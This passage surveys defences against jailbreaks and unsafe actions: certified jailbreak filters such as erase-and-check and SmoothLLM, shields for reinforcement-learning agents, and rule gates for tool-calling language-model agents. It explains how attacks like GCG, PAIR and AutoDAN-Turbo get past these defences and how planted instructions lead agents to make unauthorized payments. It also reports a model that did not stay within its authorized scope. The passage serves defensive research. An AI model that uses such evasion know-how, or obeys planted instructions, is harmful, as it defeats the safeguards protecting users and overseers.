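### What the checks cost

The cost falls partly on safe prompts. Erasing up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks, and a mistake in any one of them blocks the prompt. If each check wrongly flagged a safe prompt 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the share of safe prompts blocked would be

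$$1-0.99^{21}\approx 0.19.$$

Kumar and colleagues measured a much smaller loss at this length, about 3 per cent with Llama 2 and 2 per cent with DistilBERT. Shortened versions of one prompt resemble each other, so a filter tends to classify all of them correctly or several of them incorrectly. The DistilBERT filter was also trained on shortened safe prompts.

But ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts for that test, and the procedure may do worse on prompts from real users. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested erase-and-check on 541 ordinary instructions with specific requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. The share of instructions that the model Qwen2.5 followed correctly fell from 61.6 to 34.4 per cent. The loss evidently depends heavily on the prompts and on how the defender sets up the procedure.

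The theorem itself makes some false alarms unavoidable. If the filter flags "How do burglars open a locked door?", then erase-and-check must also block "How do burglars open a locked door? I want to buy a lock that stops them." The second sentence changes what the person is asking for, but it counts as an attack under the theorem.

An attacker can also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. Kumar and colleagues extend the procedure to cover one block inserted anywhere and tokens scattered throughout the prompt. The same proof works because one of the erasures always restores the clean request, but the number of erasures grows quickly. The table lists the number of checks for a 30-token prompt and up to six added tokens.

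| Where the attacker may add tokens | What the procedure erases | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | the last one to six tokens | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | every run of up to six tokens | 166 |
| Anywhere, scattered | every set of up to six tokens | 768,212 |

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens, and 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. They also tried checking only a random 30 per cent of the erasures at the end of a prompt. This still caught more than 90 per cent of the GCG attacks, but it has no certificate, because it may skip the one erasure that restores the clean request.

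All three versions cover only additions to the request. If an attacker replaces a word, erasing words cannot restore the original. The reworded request then counts as a new clean request, and the guarantee applies only if the filter flags it.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead exploits the fragility of GCG's suffixes. Changing 10 per cent of a suffix's characters was often enough to reduce the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent. The defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt, replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each with random ones, and has the model answer every copy. A program called a judge then labels each answer as acceptable or objectionable. If more than half of the answers are objectionable, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns an acceptable one, so a tie counts as safe.

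The certificate assumes that the attack is $k$-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least $k$ characters of the suffix change and succeeds if fewer do. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single noisy copy gets an acceptable answer. The probability that the whole system returns an acceptable answer is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many of the random changes land in the suffix. The prompts that GCG produced for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10 per cent of the prompt replaces 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the suffix. If the attack fails after eight changes to the suffix, $\alpha$ is about 0.78, and a vote of ten copies succeeds 99.0 per cent of the time.

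| Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that a vote of ten is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 36.7% |
| 0.6 | 83.4% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% |

The vote amplifies whatever tendency the single copies have. It raises a 0.8 chance of success to near certainty, but makes a 0.2 chance much lower. The result also depends on how ties are counted. If a tie counted as a failure, the last figure in the table would be 96.7 per cent.

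This guarantee is weaker than the one that smoothing gives for images, which covers every attack within the certified radius. Robey and colleagues instead derive their guarantee from the assumption that the attack is fragile. A defender can measure $k$ for known attacks but not for unseen ones, and a robust attack may have no such $k$.

The defence works well against GCG in practice. The attack succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to undefended Vicuna and about half of those to undefended Llama 2. Using more than six copies reduced the success rate to below 1 per cent for both models. The defence requires $N$ times as many runs, and the model loses some ability. With 5 per cent of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent.

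### A more realistic assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For random replacements, the curve that fitted best was

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

so about 1.3 per cent of attacks would survive any number of changes. They therefore relax the assumption. An attack is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters of the suffix have changed. To get $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05 on this curve, $k$ has to be at least 6.

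The new lower bound on $\alpha$ is the old value multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 lowers $\alpha$ from 0.78 to 0.74, and the vote's success rate from 99.0 to 97.7 per cent. The drop is small and the bound is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ is still an estimate from known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't constrain an attacker with a sturdier suffix.

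### Repairing the disrupted copies

Much of SmoothLLM's loss of ability comes from its random typos, which make a prompt harder for the model to understand. Lin and colleagues add a repair step. Their system changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then corrects the copy with an operation such as spell-checking, summarising or paraphrasing. The model then answers the corrected copies, and the system takes the vote. On the 541 instructions, Qwen2.5 scored 58.0 per cent with this defence and 61.6 per cent with no defence.

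Their theorem says how often a single copy has to be refused for the vote to be reliable. The vote fails with probability at most $\eta$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

For ten copies and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish $\alpha$ for any attack. It converts a refusal rate measured on single copies into a refusal rate for the vote, and the measured rate may not hold for the next attack.

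### A certificate from hidden tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Like RanMASK, the method takes a vote over copies of the prompt with randomly hidden tokens. The model is also trained to recognise harmful requests from fragments. The paper reports that, with 70 per cent of the tokens kept, the method certifies its verdict on GCG prompts against changes to 14.6 tokens on average.

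The proof does not support this figure. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem as stated requires the winning verdict to lead by more than $1-2\rho$ as a share of the vote, but the derivation gives $2-2\rho$. If one token is changed and each copy keeps 70 per cent of the tokens, $\rho$ is 0.3. The stated condition then requires a lead of more than 0.4, while the derived one requires more than 1.4, which is impossible because a lead can't exceed 1.

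A simple example shows that the derived condition is correct. Cheng and colleagues describe a classifier that switches its verdict whenever a certain trigger token appears in its input. If the attacker inserts that token once, it appears in 70 per cent of the copies, so the majority verdict switches. The table compares the reported figures for GCG prompts with the maximum the derivation allows.

| Tokens kept | Reported average number of changes certified | Most that the proof allows |
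|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 18.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 22.5 | 1 |

The attack tests in the same paper are experimental evidence that the defence may be good, and they don't rely on the theorem. When the defence kept 70 per cent of tokens, it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent while barely affecting ordinary performance.

### Whether the premises hold for fluent prompts

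The guarantee for erase-and-check holds only if the attack adds a limited number of tokens, and the guarantee for SmoothLLM holds only if the attack fails when a few characters change. GCG attacks fit both conditions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences, including these two, on six open-weight models, using 13,800 evaluation records. It found that the theorems' conditions mostly do not hold for fluent prompts, whose harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole text, and that no defence protected the models consistently.

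The audit doesn't refute the theorems, whose guarantees apply only when their conditions hold. It is also a preprint from August 2026. Its prompts were mostly public ones not tailored to the defences, so a determined attacker might do better. An automated classifier labelled the answers, and people checked only some of the labels. Four of the six models refused every single-turn prompt even without a defence, so single-turn tests on those models could not show whether a defence helps.

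However, results from the defences' own developers support the same conclusion. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna about a hundredfold, but only halved that of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes readable prompts. Lin and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5 against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, a more recent attack that also writes readable text. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that succeeded.

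| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Disrupt and repair | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Every defence helped somewhat, and erase-and-check did best against both kinds of readable prompt. But about a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeeded, and erase-and-check cut the model's score on ordinary instructions by almost half.

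### Stable, right and harmless

A certified detection rate of 92 per cent can be mistaken for a claim about harm because three claims are easily confused: that the filter's verdict is stable, that the verdict is right, and that the model's answer is harmless.

The erase-and-check theorem establishes stability. Its proof does not assume that the filter detects harm, so it holds for any filter. A filter that flags every prompt beginning with a vowel would satisfy the theorem, as would one that flags nothing, since the inequality becomes $0\ge0$. A filter that flags everything would be useless, even though its certified detection rate would be 100 per cent.

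Testing is needed to check whether the filter's verdict is right. The 92 per cent comes from comparing Llama 2's verdicts with the labels of the AdvBench requests, and the theorem only extends that result to attacked versions of the same requests. It gives no guarantee for the remaining 8 per cent, about 42 requests. Some requests also have no single right verdict, because a locksmith and a burglar may type the same question.

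Even when a filter classifies a prompt correctly, the model's answer may be harmful. For example, an innocent question about a medicine may get a reply that gives a dangerous dose. SmoothLLM addresses harm more directly because its judge evaluates the answers, but Robey and colleagues take that judge as given and acknowledge that deciding what is objectionable is often subjective. They also found that when the noise was heavy, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several commonly used judges wrongly label that reply a successful attack. Accepting a harmful answer would be a more serious mistake, because it would count as a success for the defence. The 99.4 per cent in the formula is therefore the probability of returning an answer that the judge accepts.

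Even a judge that assessed every single exchange correctly would pass a harmful task that someone had split into harmless requests. Proving a bound on all the answers a model might generate, rather than on a vote over ten of them, requires a different method.

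## Building a shield that blocks unsafe actions of a learning agent

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a formal rule. It is computed from the rule and a model of the environment. When a system acts by steering a vehicle or opening a valve, an engineer can sometimes specify exactly which actions to block, whereas deciding which text a safety filter should block requires judging what the text means.

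Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. Trial and error is dangerous in a real car, so designers specify the limits separately, often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step, F *p* that it holds at some step, and X *p* that it holds at the next step. For example, "The vehicle never hits the wall" becomes G(gap ≥ 0).

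### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in five steps:

1. Write the safety rule in LTL.
2. Turn the rule into a safety automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken.
3. Write an abstract model of the environment that includes everything the real environment might do.
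4. Combine the two into a game between the agent and the environment, and compute the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
5. Allow only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

Suppose the gap between a vehicle and a wall is $g$, and the vehicle's speed is 0, 1 or 2. At each step its speed changes by at most one, and then the gap shrinks by the new speed. A gap below 0 is a crash. The automaton for this rule needs only two states, "no crash yet" and "crash".

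The calculation of the safe states starts with every state where the gap is 0 or more, and removes any state in which all the available actions lead out of the set. At gap 0 and speed 2, the next speed is at least 1, so the gap becomes negative whatever the vehicle does, and this state is removed. A second pass removes nothing more, so the calculation ends. The table lists the next speeds that the shield allows.

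| Gap | At speed 0 | At speed 1 | At speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

With gap 2 and speed 1, accelerating leads to gap 0 at speed 2. The vehicle has not crashed yet, so a filter that checked only one step ahead would allow the move. The shield blocks it because a crash would follow on the next step.

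Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank to illustrate a rule that needs memory. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch, so the automaton has to track the time since the last switch. The model specifies only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The combined game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would raise the level from 93 to 99, the highest the rule permits.

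### Why the network needs no proof

The guarantee covers every sequence of actions that the shield allows, so it holds for any policy, including one that picks actions at random. Unlike tools for verifying neural controllers, shielding doesn't require bounds on the outputs of the network that proposes the actions. The guarantee also holds after the network is retrained.

How hard a shield is to build depends on the rule and the abstract model. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a deep network played the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen, but the shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. It got these values directly from the game simulator. A shield in a real submarine would need sensors for them, and if a neural network estimated the values from a camera picture, its errors could cause the shield to allow unsafe actions.

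### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The first method requires a learning algorithm that accepts a different list of actions at each step. The second works even with a finished policy that can't be changed.

When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the agent's original proposal. Suppose the vehicle's agent proposes accelerating at gap 2 and speed 1, and the shield makes it keep its speed. The designer can punish the proposal or give it the reward earned by keeping speed. In the second case, the agent may learn that accelerating is a good choice there, because it never experiences the crash. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either scheme, because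 even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

The shield's choice of replacement for an unsafe action also matters. The basic version picks an arbitrary safe action, which might be to brake. In a gentler version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the first safe one. If the agent ranks "accelerate" first and "keep speed" second, and only accelerating is unsafe, the agent keeps its speed.

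### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of environment. They published reward curves and descriptions instead of counts of violations.

| Environment | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | do not hit walls or a moving opponent; in one version, do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | only unshielded robots got negative rewards |
| Car driving round a block | do not hit a wall | the shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
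| Seaquest | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a diver | no violations with the shield, and about the same reward |
| Water tank | as above | agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones were much faster |

Computing each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took about two seconds or less. The car's shield was simple because its only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. At each step the car moves 3 pixels and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its minimum turning radius is about 23 pixels, which leaves it plenty of room to turn away from a wall.

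### Shields for risks that nobody can remove

Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail on 10 per cent of attempts, leaving its speed unchanged. An all-or-nothing shield has to assume that they might fail every time, so it would never let the vehicle move. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) instead calculate each action's risk, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action now and the safest actions from then on.

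At gap 2 and speed 1, braking leads to a crash only if the brakes fail three times in a row, so its risk is 0.001. Keeping the speed leaves room for only one failure, which gives a risk of 0.01, and accelerating has a risk of 1. If $r(a)$ is the risk of action $a$ and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest risk available, the shield allows $a$ when

$$\delta\cdot r(a)\le r_{\min}.$$

The designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so the vehicle has to brake. At 0.05, it allows actions with up to twenty times the lowest risk, so the vehicle may either brake or keep its speed. Lower values give the agent more freedom, so Jansen and colleagues suggest reducing $\delta$ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

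This formula has a weakness when one action has no risk. A vehicle parked at gap 3 can stay parked with zero risk, while setting off has a risk of 0.001. Any $\delta$ above 0 blocks setting off, and a $\delta$ of 0 allows every action, including those that are certain to cause a crash. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) compares the risk with a fixed limit instead. With a limit of 0.05, the parked vehicle may set off. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

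A limit on each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. A vehicle with a 1 per cent risk of crashing on each trip has about a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 100 trips. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield allowed each one. A stricter shield could assume the worst later choices, but it might leave the agent with no allowed action.

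They tested the method on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. A full model of one maze had about $10^{50}$ states. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduced this to about $10^{12}$, and the shield looked only ten steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
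|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends when the player has collected every dot or a ghost catches him, so every lost game is a safety violation. Even with the shield, ghosts caught the player in 16 per cent of games in the smallest maze and in essentially all games in the largest. The higher score in the largest maze shows only that he survived longer before being caught.

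Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. They also save computation by calculating the risk from each ghost separately and combining the results as if they were independent, which may have contributed to the problem. If a player is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, each separate risk is low because he could escape either ghost alone, but he cannot escape both.

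In a simulated warehouse, a forklift truck had to deliver packages without colliding with other trucks. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16 to 71 per cent and the average score from −186 to 420.

### When the model is wrong

A shield can allow unsafe actions if its model of the environment is wrong. Suppose a wet road makes the vehicle slide one unit further whenever its new speed is 2, and the model omits this. At gap 3 and speed 1, the shield allows acceleration because the model predicts a gap of 1. The vehicle instead reaches gap 0 at speed 2 and crashes on the next step. A shield computed for the wet road would allow acceleration at speed 1 only if the gap were at least 4.

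Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation can happen only after the environment does something the model excludes. The shield can detect this when the gap turns out to be 0 instead of 1, but in this example that is too late to prevent the violation. Their construction also counts such a mismatch as a win for the agent, since the guarantee no longer applies, and from then on the shield allows every action. In a real system, it would be wiser to trigger an emergency stop.

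Building the model is also the main practical obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer write that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields, partly because writing the models requires expertise in special modelling languages. Their software computes a shield from a model and connects it to standard training programs, but the user still has to supply the model, except for a set of ready-made grid worlds.

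#### Robust shields learned from samples

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the probabilities from samples and allowing for the error. Suppose the brakes worked in all 100 test stops. The plain average puts the probability of failure at zero, but a 95 per cent confidence interval goes up to

$$1-0.025^{1/100}\approx 0.036.$$

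At gap 0 and speed 1, a single failure causes a crash. A shield based on the average would assign this state zero risk, while a robust shield assigns it a risk of 3.6 per cent. If the designer permits a risk of 1 per cent, the robust shield allows the state only after 368 stops without a failure.

The method also limits the risk over the whole run. The agent starts with a risk budget, such as a 5 per cent chance of ever breaking the rule, and each decision has to leave enough of it for what may follow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the budget, for any probabilities inside the intervals. Under further conditions, they also prove that for each safe policy, the shield allows some policy that earns nearly as much reward.

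The tests covered two versions each of a video-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a PAC-MAN game, with up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The robust shields met the required level of safety, while shields based on plain averages often failed when the number of samples was small or moderate. With few samples, agents using the robust shields earned less reward, and sometimes the intervals were too wide to build a shield. The proof matters more than the safety measurements, because each measurement used only 15 games, too few to distinguish a policy that is safe 95 per cent of the time from one that is safe 99 per cent of the time.

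The proof holds with 95 per cent confidence, and only for the system that produced the samples. In the experiments, that system was a simulator that could start from any state and try any action. If the simulator doesn't include wet roads, the shield's model won't account for them.

#### Recovery-based shields

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, October 2026) trains two policies at once, a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching permanently to the backup policy. If that risk exceeds the allowance for the step, the backup policy acts instead. The rejected action gets a value of zero, the lowest possible because rewards in this setting are never negative, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it.

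The method has three modes, depending on how the shield gets its risk estimates.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimate | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | a known model | from the start of training |
| Model-based | a model estimated during training | with high probability, after enough visits to every combination of state and action |
| Model-free | risk values learned directly, without a model | once learning has converged |

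Without a known model, the agent has to gather experience, including experience of dangerous actions, before the guarantee applies. Halving the permitted error also quadruples the number of visits needed. These modes suit training in a simulator better than training a real car.

The theorem behind all three modes seems to need a stronger condition. It assumes that the backup policy starts with a risk below the total limit and that the allowances for all steps sum to at most that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, the first move carries an unavoidable risk of 4 per cent, and the second step has an allowance of 3 per cent, of which the task policy uses 2. Both conditions hold, but the total risk is $0.04+0.96\times0.02$, or about 5.9 per cent. The reasoning supports a limit twice as high. The original limit is correct if the backup policy starts with no risk, as with a vehicle that can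 stay parked.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also uses a known model and divides a risk budget among the possible next states.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety | RECREG: reward | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 96% | 95.1% | −21.4 | 99.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 1.00 | 97.8% | 0.93 |
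| Grid with bombs | 99% | 99.7% | 26.3 | 98.5% | 19.0 |
| Small PAC-MAN | 99% | 99.7% | 0.995 | 99.3% | 0.966 |

RECREG, the simpler method, earned more reward than ProbShield in all four comparisons, probably because ProbShield's agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by an amount within the reported error.

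A version for Seaquest uses a neural network to learn its model from the game. It had a low rate of violations and got more reward than the other safe methods tested, but its guarantee depends on the learned model being accurate, and nobody has proved that it is.

### Continuous states and partial observation

The calculations so far go through a finite list of states. A drone's position is continuous, so Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a formula called a control barrier function, which must never become negative. For a drone that has to reach a charger in time, the function is the time left minus the longest time the flight could take:

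$$b=\tau-\frac{D+u_c\,\tau}{u_{\max}-d_{\max}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the distance to the charger, $u_c$ the charger's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the drone's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the strongest wind. Suppose the charger is on a truck 120 metres away that moves at up to 1 metre per second, and the drone has 60 seconds left. If the drone's top speed is 5 metres per second and the wind is at most 1 metre per second, the flight takes at most $180/4=45$ seconds, which leaves 15 seconds to spare. The drone can explore freely until the spare time runs out, and then the method corrects its commands to send it to the truck.

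Yüksel and colleagues tested this in simulations. The formula assumes a drone that can move immediately in any direction. A full treatment of vehicles that must turn first, such as cars, was outside their scope.

Partial observation means the agent can't see the exact state. If the vehicle's sensor can't distinguish gap 2 from gap 3, a shield has to block acceleration at speed 1 at either gap, because accelerating would be unsafe at gap 2. The shield also has to track all the states the vehicle might be in and make sure that at least one action remains safe in all of them. Goodall and Belardinelli note that earlier work can guarantee safety in this setting if the possible transitions between states are known.

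*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticises shields that divide actions into safe and unsafe, because they ignore sensor noise. It instead combines the agent's policy with the noisy readings to produce a safer policy. This suits a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time, but it gives up the absolute guarantee of safety.

### Why "never" is easier than "eventually"

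Every violation of a "never" rule happens at a definite step, so a shield can work backwards from that step and block the action that would make the violation unavoidable.

No single step can break the rule "the drone eventually returns to its charger," because a drone that has stayed away for an hour may still return. A shield that blocks only violations will therefore let the drone delay forever.

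A deadline solves this by turning the rule into a "never" rule: the drone must never let the time run out. The automaton then has to count steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver takes 31 states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require a robot that hits a bomb to reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for one more step. That automaton has 22 states, which increases the shield's model from 225 states to 4,950. A longer deadline or a second deadline rule makes the model even larger.

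An agent can also easily satisfy "never" rules without doing anything useful. A parked vehicle never hits the wall, so the reward has to favor moving.

### Whether a shield holds back learning

Jansen and colleagues object that a strict shield limits what an agent can explore and learn about its environment, and that sometimes no policy can satisfy the strict rule. They propose tolerating a small risk instead.

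Alshiekh and colleagues reply that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster, because they spent less time on failures. They also say that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge behind a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* argues that all-or-nothing shields lack this convergence guarantee in deep reinforcement learning. The two claims are compatible, since many deep learning algorithms have no proof of convergence even in an ordinary MDP.

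The way a shield intervenes can still make an agent learn a worse solution. On the larger grid, agents that proposed one action at a time, or were penalized for corrected actions, settled on a longer path than necessary. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

The criticism is strongest when the model is too cautious. A shield computed for a wet road also blocks acceleration at gap 3 on a dry road, and it will keep doing so, however long the agent trains, until someone updates the model. Robust shields reduce this problem because more samples narrow the intervals. In tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the reward approached that of a shield with the exact model.

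## Turning rules for language-model agents into checkable action constraints

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions a developer has connected to the model, such as `pay(payee, amount)`. The model writes each call as structured text, and ordinary software runs it. A second program, often called a gate, can therefore read the call's name and arguments beforehand and block any call that breaks a rule.

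Nobody has a complete model of the customers, websites and databases such an agent deals with, so a gate can't predict what a call will lead to, as a shield does. It can only compare the proposed call with what has already happened. If an agent cancels a customer's flight to rebook it, and the gate then blocks the new booking because the fare breaks a rule, the customer is left without a flight even though the gate applied the rules correctly to both calls.

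The rules are also written in prose, and developers often just put the company's policy in the model's prompt. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works on τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. In the airline tasks, 66.3 per cent of an open model's record-changing calls broke the policy, or 36.8 per cent under a more lenient reading of the policy's confirmation clause.

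### A payment rule, step by step

The first step in making a rule checkable is to list the tools and everything the gate can observe. *PROBE* (2026) lists the dialogue, the tool calls, their outputs and the state of the environment. The rule "no payment above 500 unless the user has confirmed since the payee last changed" needs only three kinds of event: a change of payee, a confirmation, and a payment with its amount.

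The second step is to translate the sentence into temporal logic. The operator S stands for "since": *p* S *q* means that *q* held at some step and *p* has held at every step after it. The rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pay}(a)\wedge a>500\;\Rightarrow\;(\neg\,\text{change})\;\mathbf{S}\;\text{confirm}\big).$$

The third step is to check each call against the log before it runs.

| Step | Event | Confirmed since the last change? | Gate's decision |
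|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | payee set to account A | no | allow |
| 2 | user confirms | yes | none needed |
| 3 | agent proposes paying 800 | yes | allow |
| 4 | payee changed to account B | no | allow |
| 5 | agent proposes paying 800 | no | refuse |

The gate needs to store only the yes or no in the third column. After the refusal, the agent can ask the user, and the payment goes through once the user confirms.

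The confirmation has to come from the user. An email the agent reads might claim that the user approved the transfer, and the agent might repeat the claim. Yu and colleagues therefore take facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. But a typed "yes" may answer a different question, so a button that displays the payee and the amount is safer.

The rule also permits things its author may not have wanted. The confirmation at step 2 covers any number of payments to account A, of any size, and the agent can send 800 to account B in two instalments of 400 without asking. The gate in *NOMOS* accepts each confirmation for only one change to the records. This stops one confirmation from covering several payments, but it is stricter than the sentence. The policy's owner has to decide which rule they mean.

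### Three groups of rules

| What decides the rule | Examples | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| The call | the amount is at most 500; the file is in the project folder | the arguments, and sometimes a database lookup |
| The history | the user has confirmed; the customer identified themselves before seeing an order | a reliable log |
| Interpretation | the action is within the scope the user intended | a judgement by a person or a model |

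Like a shield, a gate can't enforce an "eventually" rule that has no deadline. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks these rules when the run ends, for example that a citation must eventually follow every search.

The third group matters in practice. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Whether an email's text is harmful also belongs in this group, because a gate can restrict who receives the email but can't check whether its text is harmful. One option is the policy language described in *Sapien* (2026), which hands such conditions to a language-model classifier, though the classifier can make mistakes.

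The other option is to replace the condition with one a program can check. Yu and colleagues let a banking agent send money only to payees whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. They tested this rule on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Without the rule enforced, 46.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, while none of the 288 succeeded with it.

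The substitute rule still differs from what the user intended. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent the planted payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows. The gate also blocked a legitimate request to pay a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

### How errors enter the translation

A language model can translate a whole policy document into rules in minutes, but many of the rules don't work. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for an online shop. One candidate required the customer to log in before the agent used any tool, including the two tools that log customers in. Another required the user's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. A stronger model made similar mistakes, including a login rule that would have blocked every call.

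A program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but not a rule that works and has the wrong meaning. For example, "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" in a telecom policy became a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old runs without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded.

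Translations can also be too lax. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so it would accept another customer's card unless another check caught it. The printed login rule is too strict, because it mentions only email, while the policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode. The full specification may fix both errors, but a reader could easily miss either one.

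Replaying successful runs mainly exposes rules that are too strict, so a tester also needs traces that the gate should refuse. The table shows tests of two plausible mistranslations of the payment rule.

| Trace | Correct decision on the payment | "The user has confirmed at some point" | "Block only after an unconfirmed change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| change, confirm, pay 800 | allow | allow | allow |
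| change, pay 800 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| change, confirm, change, pay 800 | refuse | **allow** | refuse |
| pay 800 to a payee saved long ago | refuse | refuse | **allow** |
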